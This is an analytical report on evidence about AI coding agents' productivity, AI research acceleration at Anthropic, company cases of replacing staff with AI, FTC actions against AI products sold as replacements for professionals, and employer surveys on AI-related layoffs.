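*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares 806 open-source projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor by April 2025 with matched projects that never did. Adopters wrote code faster, but only for a short time, and their code remained more complex. Complex code takes longer to understand and change, so a manager who measured only the first weeks would have overestimated the benefit of Cursor. The models behind Cursor have improved greatly since then and may now write simpler code.

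Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies instead of open-source projects. In 2025 he compared organizations that used Cursor, before and after it introduced its agent, with organizations that did not use it. According to Plushcap's summary of the study, merged pull requests increased by 39%. A merged pull request is closer to finished work than a line of code, because someone at the company accepted it. However, fast-growing companies may be more likely to buy new tools, and their output would have risen anyway.

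Google Cloud's research program DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals about their teams for its 2025 report. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) conclude that AI "amplifies what's already there", making strong teams better but not fixing weak ones. The 2024 survey had linked more AI use to worse results. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach (2026) recounts that for every 25-point increase in the share of people using AI, teams released software 1.5% less quickly and 7.2% less reliably.

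DORA's overall results were better in 2025. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the change was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". According to Dubach, more AI use still went with less reliable releases. DORA had also changed its method and now reported effects in standard deviations, so the two years' figures can't be compared directly. The survey offers a weaker comparison than the repository studies because the same person reports both the team's AI use and its performance, and about 90% of respondents already use AI.

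### From lines of code to released software

In the strongest 2026 study of coding agents, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to find out when each developer first used AI. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately. To check whether adopting any new tool produced a similar rise, they repeated the comparison with coding tools that contain no AI.

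They grouped the AI tools into autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the estimated output of developers who used all three, relative to what they would have produced without AI. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves with a short description, and a release is a version that a project publishes for people to use.

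| What the researchers counted | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An AI company and a skeptic could both cite this study accurately, one for a seventeenfold increase and the other for 30%. Of these measures, releases are the closest to what a customer receives.

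Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people's effort at each stage limits how much of the extra code gets through. If AI multiplies the work arriving at a stage by A, and people's effort there stays the same, the stage's output rises by a factor of (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ). Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the arriving work, and ρ measures how easily extra work can make up for limited human effort. Their estimates imply that ρ is −3, which means extra work can hardly substitute for human effort.

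For example, if θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This limit is tighter than Amdahl's law because it assumes that developers never use the time they save on coding to review and release code. In practice they can, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang acknowledge that they left this out to keep the calculation manageable.

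The researchers also checked whether people used the additional software. Since mid-2025, developers have added many more applications to the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly more to Google Play, while the number added to SourceForge has changed little. In all four marketplaces, total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share of them attracted almost no users. The new applications may be worse, or customers may need more time to find them. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses.

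### What AI companies report about their own code

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

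These shares do not show how much anyone produces. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 and accepts 80 from an AI, the AI's share is 80% and her output is unchanged. If she still writes 100 lines and accepts another 400, the AI's share is also 80%, but five times as much code goes into the product. By October Pichai had dropped the measure. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido* (Fraga, 2026) reports that he considers the percentage no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

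Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its earlier staff surveys were weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized one in the company's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

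In a note that some colleagues disagree with, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa gives two reasons why even that may be too high. First, AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, tasks on which developers could use AI ended up with perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, although the uncertainty is large. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold and the research gain to about twofold. Second, people use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's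 central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Research also depends on computing power, so a company whose researchers are 2.8 times as productive does not improve its models 2.8 times as fast. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which multiplies the researchers' speedup to the power 0.55 by the growth in computing to the power 0.45. With computing held constant, a 2.8-fold speedup for researchers makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Each step of this conversion is rough, but an eightfold rise in code could easily amount to less than a doubling in the speed of research.

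### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR has since examined Anthropic's pace more directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment.

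METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

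According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the change, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was 1.4-fold. One possible reason is that Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than other companies do, which would make its scores understate its progress. Another is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

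Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR's involvement still made a difference. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, so the company had a reason to be cautious in describing a figure so close to two.

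The figures in this table measure very different things, although companies and reporters often quote them as if they all showed productivity.

| Figure | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (April 2026) | AI's share of new code | Google |
| More than 80% (May 2026) | AI's share of merged code | Anthropic |
| 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Lines merged per engineer per day | Anthropic |
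| 4 times (March 2026) | Employees' estimates of their own output | Anthropic |
| 39% more (2025) | Pull requests that companies merged | Sarkar |
| 30% more (2022–2026) | Software releases per developer | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| 1.9 times (October 2026) | Growth in the benchmark scores of new models | METR, with Anthropic's data |

### Longer reviews and more bugs

A June 2025 analysis by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, covered more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. According to Dubach's summary, teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. Their average pull request was 154% larger, review time was 91% longer, and there were 9% more bugs. Company-wide measures of software delivery did not change.

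These teams merged twice as many pull requests, each about two and a half times as large, so they merged roughly five times as much code to finish a fifth more tasks. If the review figure measures time spent reading, reviewers' total workload nearly quadrupled, but if it includes time that a pull request spends waiting, their workload grew by less.

The bug figure is also ambiguous. If it counts all bugs, 9% more bugs across 21% more tasks means about 10% fewer bugs per task. Teams that use a lot of AI may also differ in other ways from teams that use little. Dubach concludes from these figures and METR's 2025 experiment that companies gain about 10% at most. That was reasonable given the data from 2024 and 2025, but it gives too much weight to tools that developers have since replaced.

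Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than employees can check it. It now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change is merged. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the automatic review helps, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

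A company can avoid many of these problems by measuring the result it wanted. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. That estimate may be too high, but the drop in errors improved the product regardless of how many lines of code it took.

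Counts for all of GitHub are less informative. Willison describes a 2026 conference slide that showed 220 million merged pull requests and 30.3 million new projects a month, both far above earlier years. A merged pull request or new project counts the same whether it comes from someone trying out an agent in their spare time or from a bank replacing its payment system.

### Do teams with agents need fewer junior engineers?

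Teams that use agents appear to ship more software. Releases increase much less than the amount of code does, but 20% to 30% more finished work would still be enough for some employers to hire fewer people. Agents also take on tasks that companies often give to beginners. LeadDev lists refactoring large files, adding documentation and drafting test plans among the sample requests in Sarkar's study.

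However, the people who get the most from agents seem to be experienced. Sarkar found that developers accepted more agent-written code as their experience rose, by about 6% for each standard deviation. More experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent to explain code or draw up a plan before writing code. Developers can accept code that is wrong, but Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, described in *Who the Agent Rewards*, measured success. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice reached verified success about 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for other sessions. Novices also gave up more often when something went wrong.

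In the experiments with Copilot, by contrast, most of the evidence pointed to larger gains for less experienced programmers. This is probably because autocomplete helps someone who doesn't know how to write the next line, while an agent writes the code and leaves the user to decide what to ask for and whether the result is good. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a session that goes well could make its user seem more expert. But if it is real, the "junior engineer" label fits agents poorly. An agent can do many of a junior's tasks, but a team of juniors with agents would not get the results that a team of seniors gets.

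None of the studies in the second table counts how many juniors a company employs, and averages per developer can hide a change in staffing. Suppose a team has eight experienced engineers who each merge ten pull requests a month and two juniors who each merge five. The average is nine. If the company dismisses the juniors, the average rises to ten, an apparent gain of 11%, but the team now merges 80 pull requests instead of 90. If everyone had also started using an AI agent that month, a manager who credited AI with the higher average would be mistaken.

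Researchers would need to track the same companies for several years, recording their use of agents, the software they finish, their staffing by seniority and the cost of maintaining agent-written code. No published study appears to have done this. Most of the data in the repository studies come from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how today's agents perform over time. A company that stopped hiring juniors this year will not know for some time whether it has enough engineers who can review the code.

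## Companies that replaced staff with AI, and products sold as replacements

Studies of company records measure how much people produce with AI, but they rarely follow what happens after an employer decides it needs fewer people. A few employers have made that decision publicly. The useful facts about each are what the company claimed, what it tested beforehand, what it cut, what happened next and what it says now, though most of this information comes from the companies themselves. American law holds businesses that sell AI as a replacement for workers to a stricter standard by requiring them to have evidence before they advertise.

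### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After one month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers rated the assistant as highly as human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

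A month of use with real customers is better evidence than a benchmark score. But the comparison with human agents probably favored the assistant, because people presumably handled the chats it could not finish. If the easy questions go to a machine, its average time and rating look good and the agents' averages get worse, even if nobody handles any given question differently. Klarna could have avoided this by randomly assigning similar chats to the assistant or to a person.

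The number 700 is also hard to reproduce. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 agents working 160 hours a month supply only 112,000. Each agent would have had to handle nearly four chats at once, unless the 11 minutes included waiting time or many of the conversations were very short. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told Big Technology that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. That is roughly 1,600 errands per person, while the 2024 figures imply about 3,300 conversations per person. The figures may not conflict, since one errand may take several conversations, but an outsider can't tell from either total how many agents a company could do without.

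Klarna did not dismiss 700 people when it made the announcement. It had stopped hiring in late 2023, and its staff shrank from about 4,500 to 3,500 as people left, according to Fortune (2025). About 20% of employees leave each year, so the hiring freeze explains nearly all of the fall. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) says that Klarna also laid people off. The fall in headcount is weak evidence of how many support jobs the assistant eliminated, because the 4,500 included engineers, lawyers and marketing staff, and outside contractors did some of the customer service work.

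In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted in *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online guide for companies that use AI agents. Klarna began hiring human agents again for flexible remote work, and many headlines called this a reversal, which Siemiatkowski disputed. Big Technology reports that the new employees were taking on complex conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced, so at least some of their work came from contractors, not from the AI assistant. *Building an Agentic Enterprise* calls the change a calibration. That describes the assistant fairly, since it kept working, but it plays down Siemiatkowski's admission that quality had fallen.

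Klarna's published measures had not shown the fall. In both 2024 and 2025, the company reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. One explanation is that most customers have simple questions, so the few with complicated problems barely affect the average rating. A manager who watched only that average would have learned of the problem late.

By November 2025 Klarna was claiming that its AI assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA. The assistant could also explain why Klarna had refused a customer a service, which it could not do at first. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects the whole company to shrink from 3,000 people to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, Klarna could reach that size while replacing about half of those who leave. The assistant kept most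 of the routine work for about its first two years, but Klarna underestimated how many people it needed for the rest.

### Commonwealth Bank and the calls that remained

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that answered customer calls. A spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) said AI was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help".

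The bank's evidence was a claimed fall in calls of about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. If each call took ten minutes, including time to write notes, that would save about 333 hours a week, or roughly nine full-time jobs. The calls would have had to last about 50 minutes each to fill 45 full-time jobs. The bank may have counted other savings, but the fall in calls alone does not come close to justifying the cut.

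In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the Finance Sector Union says calls were increasing, managers offered overtime, and team leaders had to answer the phones. The union called the bank's claim an "outright lie". Both accounts could be true, because a bot can take 2,000 simple calls a week while the total rises by more than that, for instance if the bank gains customers or a product goes wrong. The number of people a call center needs depends on the calls the bot doesn't handle.

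The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had risen and that the 45 jobs were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarizes a report in the *Australian Financial Review*. The bank confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been an "error". Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologized. The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to other positions or take a payment to leave.

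The episode took about a month, so the bank could still reverse the decision before it lost the staff. It did not give up on the technology, and the Finance Sector Union expects it to try again (*CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*). The bot may have worked as designed, but the bank made a mistake when it inferred from the bot's results how many people it needed.

### Ford's 350 engineers

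Ford's case is the most widely exaggerated of these. In June 2026 the carmaker disclosed that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with persistent quality problems. The company calls them "gray beards" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). Ford had not advertised its AI as equal to an engineer, but Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had "mistakenly" expected good results from just introducing AI and feeding it design information (Quartz, 2026).

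The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) gives the impression that Ford had dismissed 350 engineers, replaced them with AI and then rehired them. But according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's original report, many of the 350 had worked at Ford before, while others came from its suppliers. Ford hired fewer than 120 of them a year on average, in a workforce of roughly 170,000. The return of former employees does not show that AI had taken their jobs, because people can leave a carmaker for many reasons, including retirement.

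Much of Ford's AI also differed from the systems that companies now describe as "PhD-level" or as digital employees. According to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*, Ford's automated systems, including 900 AI cameras, missed defects that experienced engineers caught. Inspection cameras generally use image recognition, which sorts pictures of parts into good and bad and cannot write a report or plan a task. Poon's remark about design information might refer to a generative system, which produces text or designs. But the hiring began around the middle of 2023, months after ChatGPT came out, so the quality problems that led to it must have started earlier.

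The veterans now train younger engineers, retrain the AI tools and look for defects before parts reach the factory. Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, for the first time in 16 years. The engineers probably helped, but Ford changed its people and its AI tools over the same period, so a single ranking can't show how much each contributed. Ford's experience suggests that its inspection tools needed experts to set them up and correct them, but it is poor evidence about whether a 2026 language model could do an engineer's work.

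### IBM and Salesforce, where the cuts have held

In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace about 30% of the company's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. IBM already had an assistant, AskHR, that answers employees' questions about matters such as pay and vacation. The company says AskHR resolves 94% of common questions without human help, and human resources staff deal with the rest.

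Two years later Krishna told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had risen because the savings let it hire more programmers and salespeople. Some later stories merged the forecast with this statement and claimed that IBM had dismissed 8,000 people and then rehired as many. Krishna had described replacing about a fortieth of that number. In February 2026 IBM said that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. The new jobs were mostly of other kinds, so they did not reverse the human resources cuts, but the plan suggests that automating one department is a poor guide to how many people a company needs elsewhere.

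Salesforce, which sells business software, made a much larger cut. Marc Benioff said its support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000, a reduction of about 44%. By then, Salesforce had used its own product, Agentforce, to answer questions on its customer help site for most of a year. Benioff said AI was handling about half of customer conversations, with satisfaction scores close to those for people. The size of the cut roughly fits that share if the conversations AI handled took about as much work as the rest.

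Salesforce told reporters that it had stopped refilling support jobs as the number of cases fell, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into areas such as sales and professional services, so fewer than 4,000 people were dismissed when it cut 4,000 support positions. In December 2025 *The Information* reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and were adding more fixed rules to Agentforce. Fixed rules make a system more predictable, but adding them did not bring back the support jobs.

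Both companies chose work that suits replacing staff with AI, because it consists of many separate requests and a person can take over the ones that fail. Each had run its system on the real work before it described the savings. Both also sell AI to other businesses, so they have a commercial reason to present their own cuts as a success. Neither has published data that would let an outsider compare service quality before and after the cuts.

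| Company | Evidence behind the decision | Jobs affected | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | One month of live use, measured by Klarna | About 1,000 fewer staff through a hiring freeze | AI does the work of more than 800 agents, with people for complex cases |
| Commonwealth Bank | A claimed fall of 2,000 calls a week | 45 planned, none carried out as announced | Called the decision an error and apologized |
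| Ford | No published trial | No documented cut | Experienced engineers retrain the AI tools |
| IBM | Use of its own HR assistant | A couple of hundred HR jobs | The cut stands, with more hiring elsewhere |
| Salesforce | Use of its own product on its help site | About 4,000 support positions | The cut stands, with more fixed rules in the product |

### Sellers must have the evidence first

A company that misjudges its own staffing suffers part of the harm itself, but when a company sells AI as a substitute for a professional, the harm falls on the buyer. In the United States, advertising law applies to such sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it. In its policy statement, the FTC (1984) says that a firm without such a basis breaks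 the law, even if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable for a claim by considering the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of testing, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have those tests. Advertisers also need evidence for claims that an advertisement only implies, if that interpretation is reasonable.

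Suppose a company advertises an AI accountant in March without testing it, and a study in December finds that the newest version matches human accountants. The company still broke the rule in March. The FTC says it will often be inappropriate to bring a case over a claim that turns out to be true, so the risk of prosecution would be lower. But the study would have to support the claim the company made in March, and a test of a better model would not show that the earlier one worked.

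The rule does not cover every label. OpenAI's 2024 claim about o1 and GPQA was objective and backed by a test, but "PhD-level intelligence" is so vague that a court might treat it as sales talk that nobody would rely on. The FTC has had an easier time challenging companies that promised the work of a particular professional.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service for $36 every two months and advertised it as the world's first robot lawyer. Its chief executive said he wanted to "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the website displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the service favorably with human lawyers. A high school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

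The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. The agency said the company had not hired lawyers to check the quality of the documents, its employees had not tested most of the features, and none of the technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of American law.

For example, the service's chatbot for suing over an assault asked the customer for a short phrase describing the incident. It then gave the same irrelevant reply to anything else the customer typed, and produced a half-page letter with the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about going to court. A lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, since the time limit for suing might have passed, and whether there were witnesses. Some customers complained that the service had not asked for relevant facts about their contract disputes and that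 its documents were unfit for use.

The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the chief executive promised to stop using the "robot lawyer" label, but the company continued to use it into 2023.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. In January, the FTC (2025) voted 5 to 0 to finalize the order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 subscribers would pay in a year, and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order normally lasts 20 years.

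The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that any of its products performs a professional service like a professional in that field unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or research that are based on the expertise of professionals in the area, that qualified people have conducted objectively, and that the profession accepts as accurate. This definition is the most useful part of the order for judging other claims. The restriction covers accounting, engineering, design, translation and medical services as well as law. DoNotPay must also keep any test or complaint that contradicts its claims for five years.

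The order binds only DoNotPay, but it applies the chain of reasoning from a test score to a job as a legal requirement. A high score on a bar exam would probably not be enough to support "operates like a human lawyer", because the claim concerns advice to real clients. The obvious test would be to have lawyers judge the service's letters and advice alongside those that other lawyers prepared for the same clients.

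### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

Air AI made the broadest replacement claim of any company in this section, saying that its software for phone calls with customers could do "the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed on August 25 in a federal court in Arizona, includes a marketing slide that compares the software with an average sales representative. According to the slide, the representative takes 3.2 months to become productive and costs $115,000 to replace, while the software starts at above-average performance, never takes time off, and lets a business "instantly hire 100,000 reps".

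The FTC alleged that the software often couldn't place a call, book an appointment, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. Buyers also had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask. One buyer spent months preparing an agent for a building company. The agent read aloud instructions in the script, hung up on people moments after they answered, and invented replies when it had no script, so he decided he could not show it to the customer. Some other buyers never received the software.

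Buyers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, and up to $100,000 for a license to resell the software. Air AI also used the claim that its software could replace workers to promise earnings. It told prospective resellers that they would receive $1 million a month if they brought in one business that replaced 12,000 sales representatives. The FTC put the total taken from buyers at about $19 million and alleged that Air AI rarely paid the refunds it had guaranteed. Much of the case concerned these promises about earnings and refunds, rather than whether AI can replace a sales agent.

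Air AI filed a defense in December 2025 but settled in March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment and suspended most of it because the operators could not pay. They have to pay $50,000, about 0.25% of what the FTC says they took. The settlement bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services. The court entered the order on March 31, 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026).

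### How far the rule protects anyone

The FTC became more lenient toward AI companies between these two cases, but not about false advertising. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Krawiec (2026), in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, the agency has mostly stopped pursuing companies for what their AI could be misused to do, but still pursues those that exaggerate what their AI can do. In 2025, for example, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines.

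The FTC usually acts after customers have paid, and it may recover little of their money. It sued Air AI two and a half years after the sales it complained of began. Buyers who want protection still have to test a product themselves or pay only for results.

The rule also protects buyers, not employees, so it does not require an employer to have evidence before it dismisses its own staff because of AI. The Commonwealth Bank had to defend its figures because a union took it to a tribunal. Where employees have no union or similar way to challenge the company, people outside it might never ask how it calculated the number of jobs.

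### What a case can show and what it cannot

Klarna's assistant has handled most of the company's chats since 2024, which is enough to refute the claim that AI can't take over any customer service work. Klarna has also gone back to hiring people, so a good average rating doesn't necessarily mean a company no longer needs them.

Cases can also show how a replacement went wrong. The Commonwealth Bank counted the calls that its bot took and misjudged the calls that remained. Any call center can make the same mistake, whatever AI it uses. Knowing about the mistake is useful even if it is rare, because a manager can check for it by forecasting the remaining work before cutting staff.

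But a list of cases cannot give a failure rate, because the cases were not chosen at random. News outlets report reversals because they are surprising. Suppose 1,000 companies replace some staff with AI and 100 of them regret it. If reporters cover half of the failures and 2% of the successes, readers will see 50 stories about failures and 18 about successes, so nearly three-quarters of the stories will describe a failure even though 90% of the replacements worked.

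The bias can also run the other way, because many failures go unreported. A company may refill the jobs under new titles, hand the work to a contractor, or let customers wait longer, and it has no reason to announce any of this. The extra overtime at the Commonwealth Bank might never have made the news if the union had not challenged the bank. Successes can go unreported too, since a firm that stops replacing people who leave doesn't need to announce it.

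Companies also choose when and how to describe what happened. Klarna publicized its claim that AI did the work of 700 agents before it went public, when it had good reason to look efficient. Ford admitted that it had relied too much on AI in the same week that it came first in a quality survey, so it could present the failure as already fixed. These statements may all be accurate, but a company that had Ford's problem and hadn't recovered would probably have said nothing.

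Timing also makes these cases hard to judge. Klarna's admission about quality came 15 months after its announcement. Many of the cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 are more recent than that, so some that look successful may not last. Others may have failed only because the company used an older model, and the same cuts might work today.

To estimate how often replacing staff with AI fails, researchers would need to list companies when they make the cuts, before the results are known, and follow all of them for several years. They would also need data on each company's workload, service quality and total labor costs, including contractors, because a company can reduce its headcount by moving the same work to another firm.

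## Surveys of employers and statistics on jobs

No study has followed every company that cut jobs because of AI, so the widely repeated claim that employers are rehiring the people AI replaced rests mainly on surveys. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell services to companies that are hiring or cutting staff, and news stories often misstate which group the percentages describe. Staff records, counts of announced job cuts and national employment data give less dramatic results, but they don't depend on employers admitting mistakes.

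### Orgvue and the "55% regret" figure

In February and March 2025, the research firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior leaders for Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. The leaders were in North America, Britain, Ireland and the Asia-Pacific region, mostly at organizations with at least 2,000 staff. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports that 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted "wrong decisions about those redundancies". That is about 21% of everyone surveyed, although Orgvue's headline applies the 55% to all businesses.

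Orgvue's release does not give the wording of the survey question. A leader who made wrong decisions may have dismissed too many people, chosen the wrong ones or handled the process badly. Only the first suggests that AI could not do the work.

Later articles often credit the figure to a different source. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* credits the research firm Forrester with the finding that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI, but doesn't give the sample or the survey question. Orgvue had published the same percentage about six months before Forrester's report came out, so its survey is probably the origin, though the matching number doesn't prove it. If so, the finding changed in retelling from "wrong decisions" to "regret", and from 55% of the leaders who had cut jobs to 55% of employers.

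### Careerminds, SHL and Gartner

Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026. All had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so the sample excludes companies that adopted AI without cutting staff. More than three-quarters said their organization had laid people off because of technology such as AI. According to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), only 8.4% would do the same again without changes.

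The answers about whether AI could do the work were more favorable. Of the respondents, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and another 66.1% said it had replaced some of them. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. A company selling AI could therefore use the same survey to report that automation had worked at least partly for nearly nine in ten respondents.

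Careerminds also overstates its result on costs. It claims in a heading that 75% of organizations found the cuts cost more than they saved, but in the figures below that heading, 30.9% lost money, 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead.

The talent assessment company SHL surveyed workers instead of managers. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain in June and July 2026. SHL published the results in October. About 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British, 16% overall, said they had been "laid off or replaced by AI" and that the same employer had then asked them back. If the questionnaire used those words, someone laid off for another reason could have said yes.

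Joshua Hong's *Fortune* article *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) gives the American figure correctly in the text, but the headline misreports it as nearly 20% of the workers AI had replaced, a different and much smaller group.

The survey's figure is hard to believe. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19% would be about 30 million. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted about 214,000 announced job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. That count misses many cuts, but it would have to miss more than 99% of them for both numbers to be right. Respondents may have understood "replaced" loosely or answered carelessly. The survey might still be a fair guide to what returning workers would want. Half of them wanted a large pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees about job security.

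In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Gartner (2026) reports that about 80% of the organizations trying out or using autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. Companies with high returns on the technology had made reductions at nearly the same rate as those with small or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, the analyst who led the work, told *Fortune* that layoffs are "not where the value is" (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*).

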